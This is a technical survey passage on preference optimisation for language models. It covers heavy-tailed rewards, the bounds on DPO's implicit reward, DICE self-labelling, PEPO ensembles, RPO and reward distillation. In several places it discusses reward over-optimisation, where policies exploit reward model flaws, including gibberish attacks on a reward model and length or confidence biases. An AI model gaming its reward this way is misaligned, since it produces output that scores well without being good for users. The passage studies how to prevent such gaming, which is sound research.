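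*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail of the reward distribution for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But it first scaled the rewards to between 0 and 1, so a "heavy" tail here means that many responses score close to the maximum. Its estimates therefore don't contradict those of Kwa and colleagues.

### Penalties on extreme probability ratios

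The χ² penalty from the four-response example responds very differently from the KL to rare strings. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) proposes a related family of penalties, the Rényi divergences of order above 1. The order-2 divergence is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. In the power-law column of the table, this divergence rises from 11.5 to 16.1 to 20.7 as the string becomes more extreme, while the KL falls towards zero.

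They prove that bounding the Rényi divergence also bounds the gain in measured reward, for a class of distributions that includes some with heavy tails but not power laws. At order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier for the coverage coefficient extends this bound to any reward with finite variance, including the power law in the table.

The experiments needed artificially heavy-tailed rewards, because open reward models usually look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They trained a 1.5B Qwen2.5 policy on the scores of a small reward model, raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power with the sign kept. The transformation preserves the ranking of responses but makes extreme scores dominate. With a KL penalty, the policy's score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed during training. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off.

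All the runs used a coefficient of 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL, so some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty, as with χPO. The same pattern appeared without any artificial change to the scores when the policy attacked the Skywork model with gibberish. The scores during the attack had a heavier upper tail under KL than under Rényi penalties. However, Kwa and colleagues' theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy, which this comparison doesn't measure.

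According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use KL as their regulariser as of 2026, and alternatives often disappear in the next generation of models.

### Tails of the implicit reward in DPO

The remaining question is whether DPO's implicit reward r̂ can be heavy-tailed. The following calculation is not taken from any of these papers, but it needs only the definition of r̂. The average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference policy's responses is Z(x), which is 1 for an implicit reward, as shown earlier. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of 1 exceeds K with probability at most 1/K. Setting K = exp(t/β) gives

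P(r̂ > t) ≤ exp(−t/β) for responses from π_ref.

The implicit reward's definition therefore gives it a light upper tail. At β = 0.1, at most 0.7% of the reference policy's responses can have an implicit reward above 0.5, and at most 0.005% can have one above 1. If true rewards are never negative, the same bounds apply to the amount by which r̂ exceeds the true reward.

The mean implicit reward is also limited. As shown earlier, a policy's KL-penalised objective can't exceed zero under another policy's implicit reward, so the mean of that reward under the first policy is at most β times the policy's KL from the reference. At β = 0.1, a policy within 0.15 nats of the reference can average at most 0.015, whereas the power-law string gained 10 points for the same KL. The heavy-tail theorem therefore doesn't carry over to the implicit reward. A heavy-tailed reward would make Z(x) infinite, so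 it couldn't be the implicit reward of any policy.

Labels can't pass extreme scores on to DPO either. If a reward model labels each pair by which response scores higher, raising its scores to the eighth power leaves every label unchanged.

The bound holds for every policy, good or bad, so it does not guarantee that the implicit reward is accurate. Policy B, which answers "Vienna" 90% of the time, gives that answer an implicit reward of 0.381. Under the bound, responses with a reward this high can make up at most 2.2% of the reference policy's output, and "Vienna" makes up 2%. A policy that always wrote the string found for Starling would give it an implicit reward of 134 at β = 0.1. This is consistent with the bound because the reference policy almost never writes the string.

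A light tail limits how often the reference policy produces responses with high implicit rewards, but DPO can shift the trained policy toward those responses. We also can't rely on the light-tail theorem, because it requires errors to be independent of quality, and there is no reason to expect that when network weights are shared.

The DPO runs on Pythia over-optimised even though their implicit rewards had light upper tails at every checkpoint. Heavy tails in the implicit reward therefore can't explain the decline in those runs.

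## Using the implicit reward to score new samples

Offline DPO never scores new responses, but some methods use the implicit reward to do so. In these methods, a DPO-trained model writes several answers to a prompt, the implicit reward ranks them, and the model trains on the ranking, with no outside label to correct mistaken scores.

### The DICE procedure

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, call their version of this method DICE. It starts from a model that has already had one run of DPO, and it needs the reference model from that run. Each round has five steps:

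1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Give each answer y the score β log(π_current(y|x)/π_previous(y|x)) − α|y|, where π_previous is the reference model of the latest DPO run and |y| is the answer's length in characters.
3. Label the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
4. Mix these pairs with pairs from the original preference dataset.
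5. Run DPO on the mixture, with the current model as both the starting point and the new reference.

The length term counters the plain implicit reward's strong bias towards long answers. Without it, the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues search for the α that brings this average difference closest to zero, which requires relabelling the samples but no extra training. An α of 0.023 reduced it to −21 characters. They also replay original pairs because they expect the self-made labels to be noisy and want the model to retain what it learned from the original ones.

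DICE compares only answers from the same model. This avoids one source of bias, since a policy's implicit reward is on average higher on its own samples than on the reference policy's, regardless of the quality of either.

### Gains by round

The experiments used Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In the self-grading rows, the model graded its own answers from 0 to 5 in response to a prompt, and these grades replaced the implicit reward.

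| | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12.7% | 10.2% | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| More DPO on the original pairs, round 1 | 13.4% | 14.1% | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| Same, round 2 | 5.0% | 1.9% | 21.0% | 24.0% |
| Self-grading, round 1 | 15.4% | 14.0% | 20.3% | 26.5% |
| Self-grading, round 2 | 14.1% | 13.5% | 21.8% | 28.0% |
| DICE, round 1 | 19.0% | 18.2% | 25.1% | 33.5% |
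| DICE, round 2 | 20.7% | 18.5% | 27.6% | 39.1% |

The gains are large, and extra training on the old pairs doesn't explain them. But most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 came in the first round, and Chen, Liu and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. They chose β for each method by its AlpacaEval 2 score, so the Arena-Hard results are the fairer test.

Much of the first-round gain depended on the length correction, as this comparison on Zephyr shows.

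| Length penalty α | AlpacaEval 2, no replay | AlpacaEval 2, half replayed pairs | Average answer length, no replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 15.9% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.0% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.4% | 14.9% | 876 |

Without replay or a length penalty, the model scored barely above its starting 12.7%. Replay helped when there was no length penalty, but it made almost no difference in the first round with the best penalty.

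### What a model's own labels can add

A short calculation, which the DICE paper does not make, shows what to expect from self-labelling alone. Leave out the length term and the replayed pairs, and suppose that the labels follow Bradley–Terry probabilities for the current implicit reward. If DPO reaches its optimum, the new implicit reward equals the old one, up to a constant for each prompt. Each round therefore multiplies the policy's probabilities by the same factors as the round before. After k runs, counting the original one, the policy is proportional to

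π_ref(y|x) exp(k r̂(x, y)/β),

where π_ref and r̂ are the reference policy and implicit reward of the first run. This is the KL-regularised optimum for that same reward at a penalty of β/k. Self-labelling in this idealised form relaxes the KL penalty and adds no information about quality. The policy that answers "Canberra" 90% of the time would do so 98.8% of the time after one more round, and the policy that answers "Sydney" 90% of the time would become just as sure of "Sydney".

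Relaxing the penalty can still help, because a β of 0.1 often leaves a model too close to its reference. DICE also departs from the idealised case by taking the best and worst of 16 answers, which gives all-or-nothing labels that push the policy further than Bradley–Terry probabilities would. Its length term adds outside knowledge that the implicit reward overrates long answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that much of the gain comes from training on text close to the model's current output.

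### How accurate the implicit reward is on new data

Self-labelling depends on how well the implicit reward ranks answers it was not trained on. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared its rankings with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers. The implicit reward's ranking matched GPT-4o's on 69.8% of the pairs, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for another explicit model trained on 555,000 comparisons. But the pairs came from the dataset built by DICE, so each contained the answers that the length-corrected implicit reward had scored furthest apart. This probably favoured the implicit reward, since pairs with large differences are easier to rank, so random pairs would be a fairer test.

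Broader tests favour explicit reward models. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. For each of three training datasets, they measured accuracy on held-out pairs and on five other preference datasets. The table averages their results over the three models.

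| Training data | Held-out, implicit | Held-out, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes between chatbots) | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

The explicit reward model won 52% of the comparisons on held-out pairs, where neither kind was clearly better, and over 90% on the other datasets. The average gap of about three percentage points is modest compared with the drop of more than ten points for both kinds between UltraFeedback or Chatbot Arena and other data.

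Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time with Gemma 2B. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 8B write new answers. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit model in both, but it was more accurate in some other tests. After training on Chatbot Arena, for example, Gemma 2B's implicit reward averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, against 56.3% for the explicit model.

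The difference carried over to the trained policy. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO on Gemma 2B, labelling new samples with either the explicit or the implicit reward. The first DPO run had brought the model to 10.1% on AlpacaEval 2. Two further rounds raised this to 13.9% with the explicit reward model's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward's. The small gain from the implicit reward resembles that of DICE without its length correction. The prompts may matter too, because DICE reused prompts from the original preference data, whereas Lin and colleagues used new ones in the later rounds.

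### The token-level explanation

The two kinds of reward model can share the same network, data and loss, so the gap must come from how they compute the score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap to the implicit reward's dependence on particular tokens.

An explicit reward model computes its score from a single hidden vector h, which represents the prompt and the whole answer. Suppose that training adjusts only the final layer. One step on a preference pair then changes the score of any other answer in proportion to

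h · (h_w − h_l),

where h_w and h_l are the hidden vectors of the preferred and rejected answers. A paraphrase of the preferred answer usually has a similar hidden vector, so its score rises as well.

The implicit reward adds up log-probabilities of tokens. If training adjusts only the tokens' output vectors, each position in the other answer interacts with each position in the preferred one. Let p and p′ be the next-token distributions at the two positions, and let a and b be the tokens that actually occur there. The interaction is the dot product of the two hidden vectors, multiplied by

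ρ = 1[a = b] − p(b) − p′(a) + Σ p(t)p′(t),

where 1[a = b] is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all tokens t. Suppose both distributions give "yes" 45% and "sure" 45%, with the rest spread thinly. Then ρ is about 0.5 if both tokens are "yes" but about −0.5 if one is "yes" and the other "sure". Training towards an answer with "yes" can therefore lower the implicit reward of the same answer with "sure". Rejected answers contribute the same terms with the opposite sign, so their paraphrases can gain.

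For one-token answers the result is exact. If the hidden vectors are fixed, a DPO step changes only the output vectors of the two labelled tokens. Any two tokens that never occurred in training therefore have equal implicit rewards, and accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the hidden vectors separate good answers from bad ones. The equal implicit rewards depend on the hidden vectors being fixed. In the city example, the hidden vector changed while the output vectors stayed fixed, and the unseen "Vienna" gained the most.

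Razin and colleagues trained all the weights in their experiments. In the simplest experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Four handwritten answers expressing agreement were preferred, and four expressing disagreement were rejected. Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked these answers perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrases with different words, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, which means they almost always ranked the paraphrases backwards.

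On ordinary data the effect was weaker, and it depended on the kind of shift. The table shows accuracy averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
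| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is evidence against a general claim that implicit rewards fail out of distribution. After training on chat, they were ten points better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The gap in the first row is also much larger than the one Lin and colleagues found on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. They had tuned β, the learning rate and the number of epochs for accuracy, so training settings may account for part of the difference.

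### Is generating harder than judging?

A competing explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder task, because it must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), an ICML workshop paper, gives this explanation and reports that producing good answers is generally harder than telling good from bad, and that the DPO objective needs more model capacity to fit.

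Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to recognise correct answers without becoming much more likely to produce them. Its implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). For δ = β this factor is about 2.7, so a model that is right once in a billion attempts can learn to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still be right fewer than three times in a billion.

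Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. Pythia 1B's implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of the test pairs, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet the model did not generate a single correct route. Learning to judge responses therefore doesn't always require learning to generate them. The result doesn't show that generation is irrelevant to DPO's performance as a policy, which they treat as a separate question.

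The workshop paper also gives token-level learning as a cause, and on this point the two accounts are closer. It argues that large vocabularies with many rare tokens make learning inefficient. It proposes removing the softmax, so that the reward uses tokens' raw scores instead of log-probabilities. This would leave only the first term, 1[a = b], in the formula for ρ. Training would no longer move paraphrases in the wrong direction, but with fixed hidden vectors it would not help them either. The new score would also no longer be the log-ratio of two policies, so the change improves a scorer but does not directly repair a DPO-trained policy.

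### When the reference moves

DICE replaces its reference model after every round, so each round's KL divergence starts again from zero, and small steps can add up to a large change from the original model. In the two-answer example, the first run moves "Canberra" from 50% to 90%, a reverse KL of 0.37 nats, and the second moves it to 98.8%, another 0.07 nats. The final policy is 0.63 nats from the original reference, which is more than the two steps combined. For long answers the excess can be much larger. If the log-ratios are normally distributed and every round repeats the same change, the total KL grows with the square of the number of rounds, so four steps of 5 nats each would end 80 nats from the original reference.

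Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse such loops mathematically. In their model the labels come from fixed preference probabilities, as if from a stable group of annotators, so any instability comes from the loop and not from self-labelling. Two settings describe the loop. The first, α (unrelated to DICE's length penalty), is how closely the reference follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for one replaced every round. The second, λ, is the share of samples that come from the current policy. With IPO, the next policy is proportional to

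π_t(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α) exp(w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from the sampling mixture. (The paper writes β for the inverse of the penalty coefficient; here it keeps its usual meaning.)

Suppose annotators prefer one of two responses 80% of the time, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1. Then w differs by 0.3 between the responses, whatever the mixture. With a fixed reference, the policy settles at 57% for the preferred response. With α = 0.9, it approaches 95%. With α = 1, every round adds another 0.3 to the log-odds, so the probability reaches 95% after ten rounds and 99.8% after twenty, and keeps rising. Chen, He and colleagues prove that, under a few technical conditions, the policy always collapses onto the top response when α = 1 and the preferences follow a consistent order. The labels in this example are sound, so the harm is lost variety.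 If a model's own mistaken reward supplied the labels, the same accumulation would favour a bad answer.

Preferences that form a cycle cause oscillation instead. Suppose there are three responses, each of which beats the next with probability ½ + a, as in rock-paper-scissors. Near the uniform policy, the IPO loop oscillates without settling if

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

For DPO the second term is 16 times as large. With 80% preferences, a fixed reference and only on-policy samples, IPO oscillates when β is below 0.17 and DPO when β is below 0.69. At β = 0.1, DPO would oscillate even if only 15% of the samples came from the current policy.

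There is also a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting policy under IPO:

α + λN/(2β) < 1,

where N is the spectral norm of the preference matrix after subtracting ½ from every entry. In the cyclic example N is 0.52, so a β above 0.26 is enough with a fixed reference and on-policy sampling. No β satisfies the condition when α = 1, the setting that corresponds to DICE. A stronger penalty within each round slows the accumulation, but only an anchor to a fixed model can stop it.

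To see how common these effects might be, Chen, He and colleagues built preference matrices from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, and iterated the formulas for 3,000 rounds. For each comparison they chose a quality at random, such as helpfulness, which makes cycles more likely. As α or λ/β increased, oscillation grew stronger in the 118 cyclic matrices and variety fell in the 4,924 ordered ones. The simulations did not use a language model, so we can infer little from them about how many rounds a real model would take to collapse.

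The same paper proves that the DPO loss has at most one optimal policy when the sampling gives every response a positive probability. (There may be none if some preferences are unanimous.) Such sampling would break the tie between policies A and B, because the comparisons would include "Vienna". But the result assumes unlimited data, and a finite set of samples misses nearly all possible texts. Unless preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the optimum also depends on which responses the sampling favours, and more data from the same source would not change that.

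### Correcting one bias at a time

DICE's length penalty corrects one known fault in the implicit reward. But when a correction stops training from exploiting one feature, such as length, the policy may exploit a related one instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and their definition covers corrections to both implicit and explicit rewards.

In their main experiment, they used an explicit reward model to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. This demonstrates substitution in RLHF but is only indirect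 evidence about DPO.

For DPO, they prove that scores on a fixed set of answers, including ranking accuracy, can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias or lowers true quality. Testing on the trained policy's own answers, while also measuring features the correction did not target, can separate these outcomes for both RLHF and DPO. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to make this distinction.

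The DICE experiments partly meet this standard because they report the length and win rate of the trained model's own answers. Doubling the length penalty shortened the answers but also lowered the win rate. The shorter answers may have left out useful content, or the model may have picked up another fault. Measuring confidence, factual accuracy and flattery at each penalty would help distinguish between these explanations.

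## Ensembles and supervised losses as substitutes for the KL penalty

DICE relies on the implicit reward of a single policy, so when that policy overrates an answer, there is no other estimate to check it against. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proposes PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation), which trains several policies on separate parts of the preference data and generates only where they agree.

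### How PEPO combines its policies

PEPO splits the data into L equal parts and trains one policy on each, with a slightly altered DPO loss. For every answer it takes the lowest of the L implicit rewards, and it then generates from the KL-regularised optimum for this worst-case reward. Each implicit reward already contains the reference policy, so the reference cancels from the closed-form optimum and leaves

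π_out(y|x) ∝ min over ℓ of π_ℓ(y|x) exp(−ζ_ℓ(x)).

Here π_ℓ is the policy trained on part ℓ, and ζ_ℓ(x) is the average of log(π_ℓ/π_ref) over the answers to prompt x in the other parts. The ζ_ℓ(x) correction makes the policies' implicit rewards comparable, since preferences determine each implicit reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

The KL penalty therefore stays in PEPO at full strength. What changes is the reward it has to balance, as in KL-PCB.

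Suppose a dataset is split into halves that both contain the comparison "Canberra" over "Sydney". Training on one half produces policy A, and training on the other produces policy B. The two policies differ only in how much probability they give the unseen response "Vienna".

| | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | "Vienna" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 88.2% | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Policy B | 9.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% |
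| Average of the two | 48.6% | 5.4% | 46.0% |
| Minimum, rescaled to sum to 1 | 75.0% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Minimum with the correction ζ | 88.2% | 9.8% | 2.0% |

Taking the minimum lowers the probability of "Vienna" from 90% to 17%. With the correction, PEPO recovers policy A exactly, because policy B had scaled down both labelled answers by the same factor and the correction undoes that scaling. But ζ can't be computed for a new prompt from a user, because the data contains no answers to it.

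The minimum helps only when the policies make different mistakes. Two copies of policy B would agree on "Vienna", and PEPO would return policy B. In the language-model experiments, the policies share the same frozen network and differ only in small LoRA adapters, so they probably share some mistakes. Splitting the data also can't remove a bias present throughout it, such as a preference for long answers.

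### The shifted loss

The altered loss for a pair is −log σ(βh + λ), with λ above zero. In the theory, λ depends on how often the data repeat the comparison. If an answer won k of n comparisons against another, ordinary DPO moves towards a predicted preference of k/n. Adding λ lowers this target to k/(n + 2), as if the answer had lost two more comparisons. The target is then 60% instead of 100% after three wins out of three, and 94% after 30 out of 30.

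The proof appears to apply this discount to both orders of every pair, which a single policy cannot do. The policy's margin for "Sydney" over "Canberra" is always the negative of its margin for "Canberra" over "Sydney", so lowering one raises the other. An earlier version of the paper treated the missing probability as the chance of a tie.

In practice λ is a tuning parameter, and the results hardly depended on its value. A constant λ weakens the loss's effect on a pair but still gives no finite target when all the pair's labels agree.

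### What the guarantee covers

An earlier version of the paper bounds PEPO's shortfall against any policy π*, measured on the KL-regularised objective. With high probability it is at most about

√(C* e^R S A² / N),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where R is the largest possible reward, S the number of prompts, A the number of responses and N the number of comparisons. C* is the coverage coefficient of π*, computed with the policy that generated the data in place of the reference policy. The May 2026 revision adds a bound proportional to the squared estimation error divided by β, which is in line with the fast rates for KL-PCB.

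PEPO doesn't need to compute C* or the probabilities behind it. This matters because UltraFeedback's answers come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available to anyone training a smaller model. Unlike χPO, PEPO measures uncertainty by how much the separately trained policies differ.

In the three-response test where χPO failed, the data policy gave the best response 93% of the probability, and the reference policy gave 99.95% to a poor one. DPO also did badly, but PEPO found the best response once it had enough data. The test used β = 0.001, so the KL penalty had almost no effect. The best response's reward was higher by half a point, so at β = 0.1 the KL-regularised optimum would choose it less than 4% of the time even with the true rewards. PEPO can correct a bad estimate, but at that β its own KL term would still keep it close to the poor reference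 policy.

The guarantee applies to the tabular setting, where the analysis counts every prompt and response separately. The proof of pessimism requires at least 3.5 log(SA²/δ) policies, where S is the number of prompts, A is the number of responses and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For one prompt and three responses with δ = 5%, that is 19 policies. For answers of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, it is more than 70,000, and the factor A² makes the bound on the shortfall meaningless. The language-model experiments used between two and four policies.

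Adding policies also has a drawback, because each one learns from a smaller share of the data. In a test with 20 possible responses, PEPO found the best one in all five repetitions at every ensemble size, but it learned fastest with three policies. This is consistent with the theory, in which the recommended ensemble is the smallest one that is still pessimistic.

### Results and generation cost

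In the language-model experiments, Zephyr 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Yi 34B were trained on UltraFeedback. A Llama 3 70B judge compared each trained model's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts with the answers the same model gave before preference training. PEPO kept a higher win rate than DPO throughout training on all four models, with larger gains on Yi 34B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two strongest starting models. On two of the base models, PEPO's best checkpoints won 76.1% and 87.2% of comparisons, more than the best checkpoints of χPO or of DPO with a supervised loss.

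The curves overstate PEPO's stability somewhat. With four policies, each trains on a quarter of the data, so after four epochs each has made only as many updates as DPO makes in one. A decline that depends on the number of updates would therefore take four times as many epochs to appear. Comparing the best checkpoints avoids this problem, and PEPO still did better.

PEPO generates answers by rejection sampling. One policy proposes a complete answer, and PEPO accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum value across the ensemble divided by the proposing policy's own value. As printed, this ratio omits the proposing policy's correction factor and can exceed 1. Without the correction, policies A and B would need about eight proposals for each accepted answer. This number grows as the policies diverge, and small differences between them multiply over the tokens of a long answer.

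This made the exact method impractical. During training the acceptance rate fell towards zero, and the sampler usually reached its limit of about 16 attempts. Answering the 805 AlpacaEval prompts and judging the answers took around 80 hours on an A100 GPU. A milder rule, which subtracts a tenth of the standard deviation from the policies' average probability, needed about 1.2 attempts per answer and took 4 hours. A third rule, used in the large experiments, takes the minimum at each token and rescales. It took 1.25 hours and is still pessimistic, but there is no bound on its estimation error.

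| Win rate against the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 72.7% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Minimum at each token | 67.8% | 65.4% | 65.3% |

According to the appendix, the rejection-sampling row used the milder rule, which is hardly pessimistic. Without the correction, it would give "Vienna" about 46% when applied to policies A and B, the same as a plain average, whereas the theory requires subtracting √(L − 1) standard deviations. An earlier version reported 67.8% for the exact minimum early in training. The best results therefore came from the least cautious rule, and some of PEPO's advantage may come from averaging several models, which often helps for reasons unrelated to pessimism. A comparison with a plain average of DPO policies would help test this.

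Memory is a smaller problem, since each adapter adds only 0.5–1.5% to the model's size. Training is also quick because the policies can train in parallel. An epoch on Llama 3.1 8B took 0.9 hours with four policies on four GPUs, compared with 3.6 hours for a single policy on one GPU.

### Adding a supervised loss on preferred answers

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, obtain pessimism from a single policy. They imagine a game in which an adversary sees the policy and then picks the reward function r that minimises

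η E[r(x, y) − r(x, y_b) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + loss(r).

Here y comes from the policy, y_b comes from a baseline policy that the data cover, and loss(r) is the usual classification loss on the preference pairs. The adversary chooses r to give the policy's answers low scores, but loss(r) penalises it if r stops fitting the labels. It can lower the score of an answer that is in none of the preference pairs without increasing the loss, so a policy that does well in this game avoids such answers.

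As it stands, the game is too hard to solve for a language model. Liu and colleagues therefore reverse the order, so that the adversary commits to a reward first. The policy's best reply is then the closed-form optimum π_r, whose value is β log Z(x), and the adversary has to minimise

η E[β log Z(x) − r(x, y_b)] + loss(r).

DPO's formula for the reward turns the bracket into −β log(π_r(y_b|x)/π_ref(y_b|x)). The reference probability is a constant, so the objective becomes the DPO loss plus

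ηβ E[−log π(y_b|x)].

When the preferred answers are the baseline, the added term is an ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on them. The method, called RPO (regularised preference optimisation), keeps the KL term, which makes the closed form available.

The supervised loss, −log π("Canberra"), is 0.13 for policy A and 2.41 for policy B, so giving it any positive weight breaks the tie in favour of A. Among policies that make "Canberra" nine times as probable as "Sydney", RPO's loss is lowest when "Vienna" has zero probability, whereas HyPO's is lowest when "Vienna" has a probability of 2.9%. RPO would suppress an unlabelled answer even if that answer were better than both labelled ones.

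Training may still reach policy B after the tie is broken. Liu and colleagues set η to 0.005. Even if this is the whole weight on the supervised loss, it is small compared with DPO's own push on the preferred answer, which starts with a weight of 0.05 at β = 0.1. In the earlier example, where training adjusts only the hidden vector, adding the supervised loss at this weight would leave "Vienna" with 73% of the probability instead of 75% when the ratio of "Canberra" to "Sydney" reaches 9. The supervised loss matters more later in training, because DPO's push weakens as the margin grows.

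The experiments followed the recipes of two released Zephyr chat models, one based on Mistral 7B and one on Gemma 7B. GPT-4 directly compared DPO and RPO responses to 150 prompts for each model.

| | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, RPO | Gemma 7B, DPO | Gemma 7B, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
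| MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

RPO is ahead in every row, but the margins are small, and a win rate on 150 prompts has a standard error of about four points. Liu and colleagues also report that preferred answers kept a higher log-probability under RPO, and take this as a sign of less over-optimisation. But the added loss directly trains that log-probability, so it would be higher whether or not the model's answers improved.

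### The dispute over the supervised loss

Under the RPO guarantee, the trained policy's shortfall in true reward against any policy the data cover well is, with high probability, of order 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The guarantee uses β = 1/√N, which is about 0.004 for 60,000 comparisons. The KL penalty therefore weakens as the data grow, and the protection comes from the adversary.

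The guarantee for the practical method also depends on swapping the order of maximisation and minimisation in the game. The swap is valid if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning it contains the averages of its members, or satisfies a slightly weaker version of that condition. Huang and colleagues object that language models don't satisfy the condition, and that without it the supervised loss gives no single-policy guarantee.

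Their four-response example, in which two candidate rewards fit the data equally well, illustrates the disagreement. In the original game, the best policy at β = 0.1 has to guard against both rewards, so it mostly gives the safe answer a₀. In the reversed game, the adversary must choose one reward first, and the policy then moves to whichever rare answer that reward favours. The supervised loss is the same for both rewards, so it doesn't affect which one the adversary chooses. If the adversary chooses the wrong one, RPO does as badly as DPO.

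If the class also contains the average of the two rewards, a supervised loss on a₀ strongly favours that average, because its optimal policy gives a₀ far more often than the optimal policy of either original reward. The DPO loss alone would not distinguish between the three rewards. RPO therefore does add protection if the network can represent something close to the averaged reward.

Averaging two implicit rewards corresponds to taking the geometric mean of two policies and rescaling it. In general no setting of a network's weights reproduces that mean exactly, so the objection to the theorem is sound. A large network might still come close enough for the supervised loss to work, and the counterexample gives little evidence about how often that would happen.

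The comparison in the PEPO paper doesn't settle this. Its version of the method applied the supervised loss to rejected answers as well as preferred ones, to approximate the policy that generated the data. Liu and colleagues used a different baseline, and training on rejected answers pulls the policy towards answers that the DPO loss is pushing down. The comparison also isn't independent, because the paper proposes a competing method.

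### Distilling an explicit reward model

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, bring back the explicit reward model but not the reinforcement learning. They first train a reward model r on the preference data, then train the policy so that its implicit reward r̂ reproduces the differences between the model's scores. The loss for two answers is

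[(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) − (r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂))]².

Like IPO, distillation gives each pair a finite target, but the target depends on how far apart the reward model scores the two answers. If the pairs are diverse enough, the policy that minimises the loss is the same KL-regularised policy that is optimal in RLHF. Distillation therefore keeps the reverse KL penalty and adds a reward that engineers can regularise separately.

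The pairs don't need labels, so they can include answers that no annotator saw. Suppose that the reward model scores "Canberra" 0.22 above "Sydney" and gives "Vienna" the same score as "Sydney". Policies A and B both fit the difference between "Canberra" and "Sydney" exactly at β = 0.1. Policy A has a loss of 0.03 on the pair "Canberra" and "Vienna", and policy B has a loss of 0.59. But distillation also passes on the reward model's errors, so if the reward model overrated "Vienna" by enough, policy B would have the lower loss.

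Fisch and colleagues deal with this by distilling from a family of plausible reward models and maximising the worst-case improvement across it. They show that this amounts to adding a second KL term to the distillation loss. Huang and colleagues group the method with RPO and raise the same objection about convexity. The two methods are connected because a supervised loss on the reference policy's samples equals the forward KL up to a constant.

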